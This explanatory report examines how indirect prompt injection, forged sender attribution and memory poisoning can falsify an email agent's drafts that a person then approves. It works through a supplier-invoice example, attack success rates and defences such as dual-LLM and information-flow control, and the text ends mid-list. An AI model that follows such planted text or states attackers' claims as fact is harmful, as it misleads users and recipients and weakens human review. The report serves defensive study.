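# How injected content can mislead the person who approves an AI agent's drafted message

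## The agent, the planted text and the person who presses send

An agent is a language model that reads material and uses tools on a user's behalf. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as a mailbox search or a send command. An email agent has access to a mailbox. When its user asks for something in ordinary words, it finds and reads the messages and files it needs, then writes a reply or a note. If the user allows it, the agent also sends the result. Some products have only recently gained the ability to send. Anthropic's assistant Claude could search Microsoft 365 mail before it could write any, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the tools for drafting, sending and organising that mail to 7 July 2026.

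Much of what such an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning material that someone other than the user could have written or altered. An outsider can place text in it to make the agent act against its user's wishes. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it instead of typing to the agent.

An attacker can influence the wording of a message even if the user picks the recipient and a person reads each draft before it goes out, because the model that writes the draft has read the attacker's text. If the wording is false and the person does not notice, she sends it in good faith and under her own name.

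### From request to sent message

For example, a purchasing manager might want to tell her company's finance lead the status of a supplier's order. She asks her agent to draft a short note and enters the finance lead's address herself. The finance lead is therefore a fixed recipient, meaning that the user or program code has set the address and the model cannot change it.

The software now gives the model one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call. The software runs the call, adds the result to the text and gives the whole text back to the model, repeating this until the model makes no more calls. In the manager's case, the agent opens the company's purchasing record and the email thread with the supplier. The record shows that the supplier has invoiced 48,000 and the company disputes 8,000,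 so 40,000 is payable. The agent then writes its draft. At the approval step, the draft waits while the reviewer, here the manager herself, reads it and decides whether to send it. If she clicks send, ordinary program code sends the note.

An accurate draft would give 40,000 as payable and mention the open dispute. Suppose someone who can write into the supplier's thread has planted text there, and the agent's draft says that the dispute is settled and 48,000 is due. The address is right, the subject is the one she asked about, and she recognizes 48,000 from the invoice, so she approves the draft. The finance lead then receives a figure that is 8,000 too high from a colleague he has good reason to trust.

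A false claim in a thread is not always an injection. Suppliers often argue their case by email, and an agent that wrote "the supplier considers the dispute settled" would have done its job well. The agent goes wrong when it drops the attribution and states the supplier's version as the company's own position, against the record. The line between a persuasive lie and an injected instruction is not always clear, and it makes no difference to the finance lead which one produced the 48,000.

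### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form field, such as the one for a name, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fixed this by marking the field's contents as data, so the database never treats them as commands.

Language models have no equivalent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces this to the way a model works. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, with no inherent distinction between data and instructions. The manager's request and the supplier's emails reach the model as parts of the same sequence. Developers can put labels around the emails and train the model to disregard commands between the labels, which makes it less likely to follow planted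 text, but the labels are tokens too. The NCSC thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be.

A second difficulty would remain even for a model that could always tell whose words it was processing, because whether a passage is an injection depends on more than its text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send the completed report to a given address. The request is something to summarise if the user wants a summary of the document, but a legitimate command if the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The sender also matters, since a question about a planned share offering may be proper from a colleague and an attack from anyone else.

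The purchasing manager wants the emails to affect the note. If the company really had dropped its objection in that thread last week, the note should say so. An agent that ignored everything the supplier wrote couldn't be misled by the supplier, but it wouldn't be much use to her. Chang and colleagues note that untrusted sources may hold information the task needs, so blocking their influence altogether can reduce accuracy.

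### How often injections succeed

The broadest recent figures come from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the contest, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI laboratories and the British and American government AI institutes. Participants wrote injections against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which the agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. An injection generally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate, the share of cases in which the injection achieves its aim, ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

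In a scenario close to the purchasing manager's, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a fake marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks tidy, and the user misses the deadline.

The attackers behind these percentages could see the whole conversation before they wrote and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is much more than a real attacker usually knows. Dziemian and colleagues therefore offer their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in the world. However, the percentages are lower because they count every attempt, including those that participants chose not to submit for judging after seeing the agent's reply. Of the 67,634 attacks they did submit, about 13% succeeded.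 Another limitation is that the models date from 2025.

The larger reservation about applying the competition to the supplier example is how it defined success. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program looked for a harmful tool call or screen action, and only the other two depended on the agent's reply alone. The competition is therefore strong evidence that planted text can steer an agent while the visible reply shows no sign of it, but its success rates do not isolate how often planted text makes a draft false.

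### Content, topic and task

"Prompt injection" covers attacks that have little in common except how they get in. Chang and colleagues sort them along nine dimensions, which describe the injection, the user's task and the system it runs in. Three of these dimensions classify the supplier example fairly precisely.

The first concerns what the attacker wants to change. In tool-selection manipulation, the attacker tries to add, remove, replace or reorder the agent's actions. For example, the user asks for a summary of an unpaid invoice, and the agent pays it. In content-only manipulation, the agent takes the same actions in the same order, but their content changes. Chang and colleagues give the example of a summary that reports the total of a $500 invoice as $50. The false note to the finance lead is also content-only manipulation, because the agent reads the record and the thread, writes one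 draft and waits, with or without the planted text.

Chang and colleagues also count changed recipients as content-only, since an address is data that a tool receives. A payment that goes to the wrong account through the expected payment tool therefore falls under the same label. In the supplier example the recipient is fixed, so the attacker can change only the words and figures of the message. They classify an injection that changes both the actions and the content as tool selection. Some attacks with that label therefore also falsify the text, and blocking the extra action would leave the false text in place.

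Topic relation describes whether an injection concerns what the user asked for. An off-topic injection directs the agent towards something unrelated to the request, such as an advertisement in place of the invoice summary. An on-topic injection targets the information or actions the user asked about. The planted text in the supplier's thread is on-topic. Readers would expect a sentence about the disputed 8,000 there, so a filter has to distinguish the planted text from honest correspondence about the same dispute.

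The third distinction is between task-preserving and task-disrupting attacks. In a task-preserving attack, the attacker intends the user's task to come out correctly but with some unauthorised effect alongside it, as when a report reaches a stranger as well as the supervisor who should have it. In a task-disrupting attack, the attacker intends the task to stay unfinished or to produce an incorrect result, and Chang and colleagues include falsified answers among their examples. The supplier attack is therefore task-disrupting, because the manager asked where the order stands and did not get the right answer, which contains the figure 40,000. The label is counterintuitive because the task looks finished. A note about the order has gone to the finance lead, and a completion test that checked only for this would pass it. Only a comparison with the purchasing record would show the failure.

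A subtler attacker might leave the figures unchanged. If the note gave the correct figure of 40,000 but added a sentence of unearned praise for the supplier's reliability, the attack would arguably be both task-preserving and content-only. Chang and colleagues single out that combination because neither checks on the agent's actions nor checks on the task's completion catch it.

All of these labels describe what the attacker intended, so an injection keeps its labels even if the agent ignores it. Success is measured separately, and the type of attack affects the result. In a small test by Chang and colleagues, a 2026 model resisted 40 standard benchmark attacks, but 7 of 40 versions succeeded after the researchers rewrote them to be on-topic, content-only and conditional on the user's request.

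### Data theft and ordinary error

Most public discussion of prompt injection is about stolen data. In one documented case that Chang and colleagues review, an attacker planted text in a public issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, and an agent working on the issue copied information from private repositories into a public place. The harm lay in who could see the information, and a defender could have monitored where the agent sent it. In the supplier example, no data leaks because the message reaches only its intended recipient, and the harm is that he believes it.

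The other related problem is ordinary model error. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, a consumer guide to the risks of handing over a mailbox, lists invented facts and misread requests beside hidden instructions, and a model could certainly report 48,000 as due without an attacker. The manager could not tell from the draft alone whether the figure was an error or an attack, though comparing it with the record would catch both. Unlike an accidental error, a planted figure is chosen to profit the attacker, who can write the rest of the thread so that it seems to fit. A low rate of accidental errors in testing therefore gives little reason for confidence about planted ones.

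### Who approves what in current products

The manager's settings determine whether she sees the draft at all. Claude asks for approval by default before it sends, replies to or forwards a message, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, the support page for linking Claude to Gmail. Anthropic changed the settings in the autumn of 2026, and this default now applies only outside Auto mode. In Auto mode, Claude can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve each action can switch to Manual or, where the option exists, set the tool to "Always ask". On Team and Enterprise plans, the account's owners decide whether members may let such actions run without asking each time.

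The exception is new. In an October version of the same page, Anthropic described approval before every send as the default and did not mention Auto mode. Engadget's advice to leave "ask before sending" switched on fits that earlier arrangement. Anthropic then announced, in a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that Auto mode would begin rolling out the following week as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* also describes a third setting, Skip mode, in which Claude does not pause and nothing checks its actions automatically.

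For Microsoft 365 mail, an organisation's administrators must consent to the new permissions and enable the write tools before any member can use them. This determines whether the agent may send mail, but not who reads a particular message before it is sent.

Claude's responses in the chat also cite the emails and documents it used, with links to the originals where available. These citations are a coarse form of provenance, a record of which source each statement in a draft came from. If the purchasing manager thought to follow the link, she would reach the thread that contains the planted text.

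Auto mode's check is a poor substitute for the manager's own reading, at least for this kind of attack. Anthropic describes it as a review of whether actions are safe or risky, and a routine note to a colleague she named looks like what she asked for, so the check would probably let the 48,000 through. On the plans where Auto mode becomes the default, she can count on an approval step only if she or her organisation has asked for one.

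## Why fixing the recipient does not protect the text

The purchasing manager entered the finance lead's address herself, and nothing in the supplier's emails can change it. But the emails can influence the note, because the agent must read them to write it. A little notation makes this difference exact and shows why some of the most principled defences against prompt injection leave a message's wording open to attack.

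### What a fixed address guarantees

Let *u* stand for the manager's request, including the address, *t* for trusted records such as the company's purchasing record, and *x* for untrusted content such as the supplier's thread. The message has a recipient *r* and a body *b*:

*r* = *g*(*u*)

*b* = *f*(*u*, *t*, *x*)

Here *g* is the code that takes the address from the request, and *f* is everything that goes into writing the note, including the language model.

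The two differ in whether they satisfy non-interference. An output satisfies this condition with respect to the untrusted content *x* if, for any fixed *u* and *t*, changing *x* never changes the output. Language models can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so for an agent the condition is that each possible output must be exactly as probable under *x*₁ as under *x*₂, for any two versions *x*₁ and *x*₂ of the untrusted content. The recipient meets the condition because *x* does not appear in *g*(*u*).

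Software has to keep the recipient fixed, and common toolkits leave that to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit). By default, all three limit which tools a model may call, but none checks whether the values it supplies are authorised. If an agent built this way has a send tool, the model fills in the address like any other value, so *r* depends on *x* after all.

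Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ordinary code between the model and its tools that compares each restricted value with a list the model cannot alter. In the main example, a compromised model proposes paying an attacker's account, and the code refuses the call because the account is not on the merchant's list. The check blocked all 48 attempts to evade it with tricks such as lookalike letters and invisible characters, and all 29 unauthorised calls proposed by an attacking model that could see why earlier calls had failed. The author was testing their own tool on simulated payments, but the mechanism is simple enough that the result is believable for email addresses too.

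Mellafe Zuvic also requires that no entry on the list come from a model's output at any stage, even before the conversation began. If an assistant had copied "the finance lead's new address" from an email into the company's contacts, a later message to that contact would depend on that untrusted email.

The same kind of check could in principle cover the message body, but someone would have to list every acceptable body in advance. A shop can do this for "your order has shipped", but it is impossible for a report on a thread that nobody has read yet.

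### Why the body cannot have the same guarantee

Suppose the thread could take two forms. In *x*₁, the dispute over the 8,000 stands. In *x*₂, the manager's director has written to the supplier to drop the company's objection, but nobody has updated the purchasing record. The correct note gives 40,000 as payable in the first case and 48,000 in the second. If the body satisfied non-interference, the finance lead would get the same note in both cases, and it would be wrong in one of them.

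The argument applies to any task of reporting on *x*. If two versions of *x* require different reports, an agent that gives the same report for every *x* must get at least one wrong. An agent that reports correctly on the thread therefore cannot be immune to its content.

An agent that wrote from the purchasing record alone, so that *b* = *f*(*u*, *t*), would be immune to injected content. This is the right design for some requests, but here part of the answer may exist only in the thread.

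### Planning before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, a model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content, and the software then runs the list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant with access to a user's email and calendar. The user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The model plans one call that reads today's calendar and another that writes an email to john.doe@company.com, with a blank where the body will go.

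Outsiders can put text into the user's calendar by sending an invitation. The assistant reads the calendar after the plan has been made, so planted text cannot add a third call or replace John Doe's address. A model chose that address, but its only input was the user's request, so *r* still depends on *u* alone.

But the assistant fills the blank from the calendar, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an injection there could "arbitrarily alter the body" of the email. John Doe might receive a schedule that omits a meeting or includes one that nobody arranged. This is content-only manipulation, since the two planned calls stay the same.

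In a more flexible version, the model writes a short program instead of a list. To send the schedule, the program reads the calendar, calls a model to format what it finds, and emails the result to John Doe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the email's body is just as exposed to injected content as before.

Even the address is safe only if the request determines it. In another of their examples, the request is "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week". The assistant has to work out who those collaborators are from recent meetings and emails, so the plan must leave the list of recipients open. In the notation above, *r* becomes a function of *x* as well.

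### A planner that never sees the draft

The dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted content. That content goes to a quarantined model, which reads it and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, as a spreadsheet formula refers to a cell, and ordinary code inserts the actual text at the last moment.

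With this design, the manager's request would go roughly as follows. The privileged model reads the request and calls for the purchasing record and the thread. The software fetches both and stores them as RECORD and THREAD. The privileged model then prompts the quarantined model to draft a note from RECORD and THREAD, and the software stores the draft as NOTE. Finally, the privileged model directs the software to send NOTE to the finance lead, and the software inserts the text.

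Planted text in the thread reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot pay anyone or forward anything. However, that model also writes the note. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that an attacker could use even a drafted response to carry hidden data, instructions to the user's coworkers, or further injections.

The separation also prevents the privileged model, the only model the thread cannot influence, from comparing the 48,000 in NOTE with the purchasing record. The comparison would be easy, but the model would have to open NOTE and read text that an attacker may have shaped, which the pattern exists to prevent.

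A developer can limit an attacker's influence by restricting what the quarantined model may return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files. A separate model examines each file and may answer only yes or no, so the worst outcome is that a malicious file is mistaken for an invoice. For the manager's note, the model could answer a single yes-or-no question about the thread, "Has the company dropped its objection?", and ordinary code would write the rest. An attacker could no longer compose sentences, but he could still change the answer from no to yes, which in this case is worth 8,000 because the code would then print 48,000.

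### Labels on everything the model writes

Information-flow control tracks which values derive from untrusted content. Every value carries a label, and a result is labeled untrusted if any of its inputs was. The developer can then attach a rule to a sensitive tool, such as one that blocks the send command when the message body is labeled untrusted.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built this bookkeeping into the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. They proved that the language satisfies a form of non-interference and verified the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program. In any program written in the language, changes to untrusted input cannot influence a value that still counts as trusted, though they may affect whether the program finishes. An attacker who cannot change a message could therefore still stop it from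 being sent.

The labels are reliable but coarse. Once a conversation with a model includes an untrusted email, everything the model writes there is labeled untrusted. If the model drafted the manager's note after reading the record and the thread together, the whole note would be labeled untrusted, including the 40,000 figure that came straight from the trusted record. Ordinary code could insert the figure separately and preserve its trusted label. But the sentence about the state of the dispute, which is the one an attacker would want to change, would still be untrusted.

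Garby and colleagues give an example adapted from the paper on CaMeL, an earlier defence. A user, Alice, asks her agent to find an email about a meeting and send a reminder. The email is from Bob. The agent wrote the reminder when given the original email, but sent Bob a cancellation instead when the researchers added planted text to it. The outgoing message was labelled untrusted in both runs, so a rule against untrusted bodies would have blocked the legitimate reminder as well as the cancellation. Garby and colleagues say that an agent of this kind could never pass such a check.

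A cleverer rule about labels would not help either. If Bob really had called off the meeting, a cancellation would have been a sensible reply with the same label. Labels record where text came from, not whether it is right. The attacked run used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the example shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens with newer models.

Unlike the recipient of the manager's note, the recipient in this example is not fixed, because the user never gave Bob's address and the agent took it from the email. Garby and colleagues then show a defended version that reverses the manager's situation, with the text fixed but not the recipient. Before anything reads the email, a planner writes a program that contains the finished subject and body and uses a quarantined model only to get the sender's address. The planted text is still in the email, but Bob gets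 his reminder because the wording was complete before the attack could reach it. The proof covers the subject and body, but Garby and colleagues say explicitly that it does not cover the recipient.

The check makes the reminder less informative. Bob learns that a meeting is scheduled and that he should confirm his availability, but not when the meeting is or what it is about. Those details would have to come from the email, and a body that contained them would fail the check.

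The language lets a program get around this by "endorsing" an untrusted value, which means relabelling it as trusted. Garby and colleagues illustrate this with a reply whose subject line is one of a few fixed categories, chosen by a model that has read the incoming email. The attacker can influence which category appears but cannot write a new one. Endorsing a whole paragraph would be a much larger concession, because the check would then pass the paragraph whatever it contained.

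### Machine-checked verdicts on dual-LLM agents

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), the most systematic formal study so far, addresses the related question of whether planted text can make an agent leak its user's data. It also starts from the premise that non-interference is too strict. In this setting, non-interference would require that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's data. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times would fail this condition, even though answering them is its job.

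Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker cannot use it to learn anything about the user's data that he could not also have learned from the reference agent, possibly by sending it different emails. If an injection makes the calendar assistant send out free times, this does not count as a leak if an ordinary meeting request would have obtained the same times.

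Dongol applied the test to 25 small example agents in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. Three of the examples are dual-LLM agents. For these, Dongol assumes the worst case, in which the attacker decides how the quarantined model's answers depend on what it has read.

| Agent | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM without tags | Leaks | The quarantined model can quote the user's private notes in an answer that the plan then sends |
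| Dual LLM with tags on private data | Secure, unless the attacker can see refused requests | The software refuses every message to the attacker that carries private data, including the honest reply |
| Dual LLM with tags, where the plan branches on an answer | Leaks | The plan sends a harmless 1 or 0, but the notes can determine which |

These verdicts do not directly settle what happens to the manager's note, because Dongol excludes attacks that make an agent do something unwanted without leaking anything, such as sending a false figure to the finance lead. The proofs also concern deliberately small models of agents, in which tags follow data but not the conditions under which the plan uses it. CaMeL's stricter mode is meant to close the gap in the last row of the table, but Dongol leaves that mode for later work.

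Two points carry over. The tagged agent is secure only because it also refuses the honest reply, the same kind of broad restriction that stopped Alice's reminder. The branching agent shows that approved wording is not enough if untrusted content decides which wording to use. A program would have the same weakness if it used a quarantined model's answer to choose between two vetted sentences, "the dispute is open" and "the dispute is settled".

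Dongol relaxes non-interference for leaks, where a disclosure that the task already permits does no new harm. The same relaxation would not protect the body, because it would accept any note that an honest agent could have written after reading some other thread. An honest agent would write that 48,000 is due if the director really had dropped the objection, so the relaxed rule would accept that note even though the director has not dropped it.

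### What the designs do prevent

Defenders of these designs can fairly reply that the designs are not meant to prevent this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present plan-then-execute as protection for the agent's sequence of actions and say openly that it does not stop every injection. An agent that pays a stranger or publishes private files can do damage that is hard to reverse. A misleading note to a colleague often does less harm, and a phone call may correct it.

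These designs block much of what attackers try, at least in tests. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of a task and an attack in the banking part of AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with planted attacks. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or a file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning before reading is generally enough to defeat it. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attack needed. The section on safeguards before and during drafting covers how well such agents perform overall.

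A manager should prefer an agent that can only write misleading notes to one that can also empty an account, but the harm a message does depends on what its reader does next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list, among an attacker's possible goals, an email that asks a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. The attacker then does not need the agent to take any forbidden action, because the coworker takes it for him. For this reason, they warn against letting internal mail skip review. Keeping a message inside the organisation would prevent data theft, but it would not stop the message from misleading the coworker who receives it.

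### Why the decision passes to a person

In one of the AgentDojo attacks, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. To refuse, the agent would have to judge the request suspicious. Labels could prevent the payment only by barring the agent from acting on any such file, including a genuine one. Garby and colleagues treat this as a limit on what information-flow defences can do. They report that the same attack succeeded against CaMeL, whose developers place it outside the threats that CaMeL is meant to stop.

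The manager's note presents the same problem. Someone has to decide whether the company has really dropped its objection, and neither a fixed plan nor a label contains the answer. The manager may remember the dispute, and she can check the purchasing record or ask her director. Unlike the supplier, she also has the authority to state the company's position.

In information-flow terms, pressing send is an endorsement, because the manager vouches for text labelled untrusted. Garby and colleagues cite Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, who built a similar defence and found that many useful tasks need information flows that no secure policy would allow. Zhou and colleagues suggested asking the user in response, and Garby and colleagues describe endorsement as a programmable form of asking the user.

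Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider one possible design for their email assistant in which the user reviews every consequential action, such as sending or deleting an email. They think the burden would be fairly low on a desktop computer, since the user has just asked for the action and expects it, but significantly higher through a voice interface. They say that a sufficiently vigilant user would prevent many attacks and could catch manipulated text. But they add that even a vigilant user could miss a stealthy attack without very detailed information about where each part of the message came from. They also warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

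Their example of a stealthy attack is data hidden in characters that do not show on the screen. The false note is in one respect harder to catch, because the manager can see everything that is wrong with it, and the figure of 48,000 matches the invoice. The section on how closely people check a model's writing covers the empirical question of whether they notice errors like this.

The scope of Alice's approval also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, her approval permits the next send command, whatever it contains. Planted text can then make the agent use the approval to send a message the attacker chose, and Alice's own reply is never sent. In another example, her approval covers only the exact text of the reply. Dongol proves that every reply she approves is eventually sent and that nothing else is, provided the injections are send commands and the model does not obey them forever. An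 attacker who can see when messages arrive may still learn something from the timing.

The proof treats the approved reply as a trusted input. That is reasonable if Alice wrote the reply herself, but the manager is approving a draft that the agent wrote after reading the supplier's thread. Approving the exact text guarantees that the finance lead receives the note the manager saw, including the 48,000 if she missed the mistake.

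## How planted text changes a draft

The harm an approved note does depends on how the planted text changed its wording. An accurate note would read roughly, "The supplier has invoiced 48,000. Of this, 40,000 is payable, and we still dispute the other 8,000." A draft can differ from this in several ways that would benefit the supplier, and planted text can cause some of them without giving the agent any instructions.

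### What changes in the note

The simplest change is a false figure, such as the 48,000. The error can also be much smaller. In a test case from *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the user asks for a recurring payment of 50 and the planted instruction is for 51.

An omission is harder to see because no sentence contradicts the record, so the manager has to notice what is missing. Suppose the draft says, "The supplier has invoiced 48,000 for this order." That is true, but it leaves out the dispute, and a finance lead who has never heard of the dispute would probably pay the whole invoice. In a similar case from Gong and colleagues, the user asks for the common symptoms of COVID-19, and the planted text contains a request for only the severe-case symptom. The resulting answer would mention breathing difficulties and leave out the cough and fever.

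Planted text can also change a draft's tone without changing the facts. For example, the draft might read, "40,000 is payable. The supplier has been very patient over a small query of ours, and we should pay today to keep deliveries moving." The amount is correct, and there is a query. But the company may not consider a query over 8,000 small, and the deliveries may be in no danger. The urgency could lead the finance lead to skip his usual checks, and the apologetic tone could lead him to concede the 8,000.

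Planted text can also add a request or link to the draft. An otherwise accurate note might end by asking the finance lead to confirm the supplier's bank details on a linked page. If the manager approves the draft, that request goes out under her name, even though she never asked for it.

Attackers' goals in existing tests only partly match these changes. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing attacks and defences, uses four goals: phishing links, product promotion, false claims that the user's access has run out, and fake system failures. A link or some promotion could fit inside an otherwise good note. A fake failure would replace the note with an error message, so the manager would at least know she had nothing to send.

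### Instructions that stay on the subject

An attacker can cause any of these changes most directly by planting an instruction that tells the agent what to write. Recent models often don't follow such an instruction when it has little to do with the user's request. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 935 standard injected instructions on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and only 0.2% succeeded.

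Gong and colleagues suspected that such results make models seem more resistant to planted text than they are. A model might reject an instruction that obviously abandons the user's task but accept one that seems to belong to it. For example, a user might ask for a workshop announcement based on planning notes that give the time as 10 a.m. A planted request for an unrelated word instead of the announcement is easy to recognise as an attack, but a request for the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. is much less conspicuous. Gong and colleagues call the second kind near-target prompt injection because the result closely resembles a legitimate answer.

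Their benchmark, published in October 2026, starts from existing tasks such as answering questions about a document, summarising it or completing code. For each task, a language model receives the request, the source text and a correct answer, then proposes altered answers, each with an instruction meant to produce it. One set of altered answers is meant to be incorrect and the other harmful, such as an accurate announcement that also discloses a private phone number. Model-based checks and human validation remove altered answers that are still acceptable.

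Gong and colleagues then inserted the instructions into the documents, without any wrapper to make them more persuasive, and gave each model three attempts per task. For comparison, they also used three instructions with fixed goals from Geng and colleagues' collection. An attack counted as successful only if the model did not deviate in the same way when it did the task without planted text. The table gives the share of language tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

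| Model | Fixed goal | Incorrect answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Every model did worse on both kinds of near-target attack than on the fixed goals, including Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. Chang and colleagues' smaller test of rewritten, on-topic attacks found a difference in the same direction.

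The manager's note is partly a summary of a thread, so the results for summaries are the most relevant. On short summarising tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.0% with fixed goals and 46.5% with incorrect answers, while Claude Opus 5 scored 1.0% and 17.0%. On news articles, the same two models reached only 19.0% and 7.0%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 88.0%. The results vary so much between tasks that none of these percentages would be a good estimate for supplier correspondence.

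The model that wrote the attacks could choose any error close to the right answer, but the supplier needs one that pays him, such as 48,000. Gong and colleagues leave open whether staying close to the legitimate answer helps an attacker whose goal is already set. The model also knew the user's request and a correct answer, while the supplier knows the dispute well but would have to guess what the manager will ask.

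The scoring is good enough for the comparison, because a few points of error would not explain the gap between 0.4% and 33.0%. Human experts agreed that 91.3% of a sample of the "incorrect" answers for language tasks were incorrect, and they agreed with the automatic judge on 91% to 93% of a sample of outcomes.

Gong and colleagues also tested agents with tools. In AgentDojo, attacks aimed at incorrect outcomes succeeded at 7.5% to 32.4% of the points where the agent read planted text, depending on the model. In AgentDyn, a newer set of simulated tasks, the range was 16.5% to 43.4%. When the agent's next step was a tool call, the check compared the tool and its main arguments with the attacker's target and ignored free text. A false sentence in the body of an email therefore could not count as a success, though a wrong date or amount in a payment could. The results show that on-topic instructions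 also work on agents, but they don't measure the effect on a drafted message.

### False data without an instruction

As an injected task gets closer to the user's own task, the instruction matters less. Geng and colleagues observe that when the two tasks align, prompt injection can reduce to disinformation, and many defences become ineffective. The supplier could write that the dispute is settled, and a filter that looks for commands would miss this statement because it doesn't contain one.

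The model may correctly treat such a claim as the supplier's statement but give it too much weight. Choi and colleagues mention a related attack on models that screen job applicants, in which the applicant hides made-up experience in a résumé. They study a different failure that they call agent data injection, where the model mistakes the attacker's text for data from a source the attacker does not control.

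In the notation of the previous section, the body of the note is *f*(*u*, *t*, *x*), a function of the request, trusted data and untrusted content. Here the trusted data includes the names of senders as the mail system records them. Let *a* be the planted text, and let *x* + *a* be the untrusted content with *a* added. If an injected instruction works, the model writes almost what it would have written if *a* had been part of the request:

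*f*(*u*, *t*, *x* + *a*) ≈ *f*(*u* + *a*, *t*, *x*)

If agent data injection works, the model writes almost what it would have written if *a* had been part of the trusted data:

*f*(*u*, *t*, *x* + *a*) ≈ *f*(*u*, *t* + *a*, *x*)

In the supplier example, the attack could forge the one event that would make 48,000 correct. The supplier sends a single email, but the model misidentifies where it ends and treats part of it as a second email, in which the manager's director drops the company's objection. The agent then reports that 48,000 is payable, as the manager would want if her director had really written.

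Telling an agent to trust only certain people does not help if it misidentifies who is speaking. Choi and colleagues tested this on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The user asked for the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended. An outsider's comment made each agent believe it was reading a maintainer's comment, and the agent proposed the outsider's command.

The researchers added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo. With GPT-5.2 and no defence beyond the model's own training, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% for injected instructions. In a simpler test, they gave six models structured records, such as emails and calendar entries, and asked questions like who had sent an email. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacked cases. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the gap between the two attacks is too large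 to attribute to the quirks of one test.

The attacker needs to know how the agent's software lays out the data it passes to the model. This is a real obstacle, but Choi and colleagues recovered the layout for every product they attacked. They also confirmed the effect in ordinary assistants. When ChatGPT and Claude had access to a mailbox and the user asked who had sent a certain message, the assistants named the person the attacker had chosen. Claude Code, connected to the workplace chat service Slack, summarised a channel and attributed one member's message to the channel's administrator.

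The users in these demonstrations got a wrong answer or summary, and no message went to anyone else. A draft that began "As our director has confirmed" would be based on the same mistake, but the study does not measure how often such mistakes would end up in drafts.

### A bias already in the agent's memory

In both of these routes, the planted text is in the material the agent reads for the task. An agent with a memory can also bring in planted text from earlier sessions. Such agents keep notes between sessions on the user's preferences, useful facts and the results of earlier work, and the software gives the model these notes as trusted context. A sentence the agent once read in *x* can therefore return weeks later as part of *t*, and the manager could search the whole supplier thread and find nothing wrong.

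In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) tested this with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. The attacker posts opinions on social media that read like anyone else's. The opinions enter the agent's memory only if the user has also installed an add-on from the attacker that summarises social media feeds. Most users would never meet this condition, but the add-on passed eight security scanners and the official add-on registry's own checks.

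Part of the study concerned email. The researchers generated 120 emails about brands, celebrity rumours, political issues and election candidates, with equal numbers supporting, opposing and neutral towards each topic. They then had the agent summarise emails and draft new ones with a biased memory. For drafts they used two measures:

- Drift is the share of drafts that lean towards the planted opinion when the user has expressed none.
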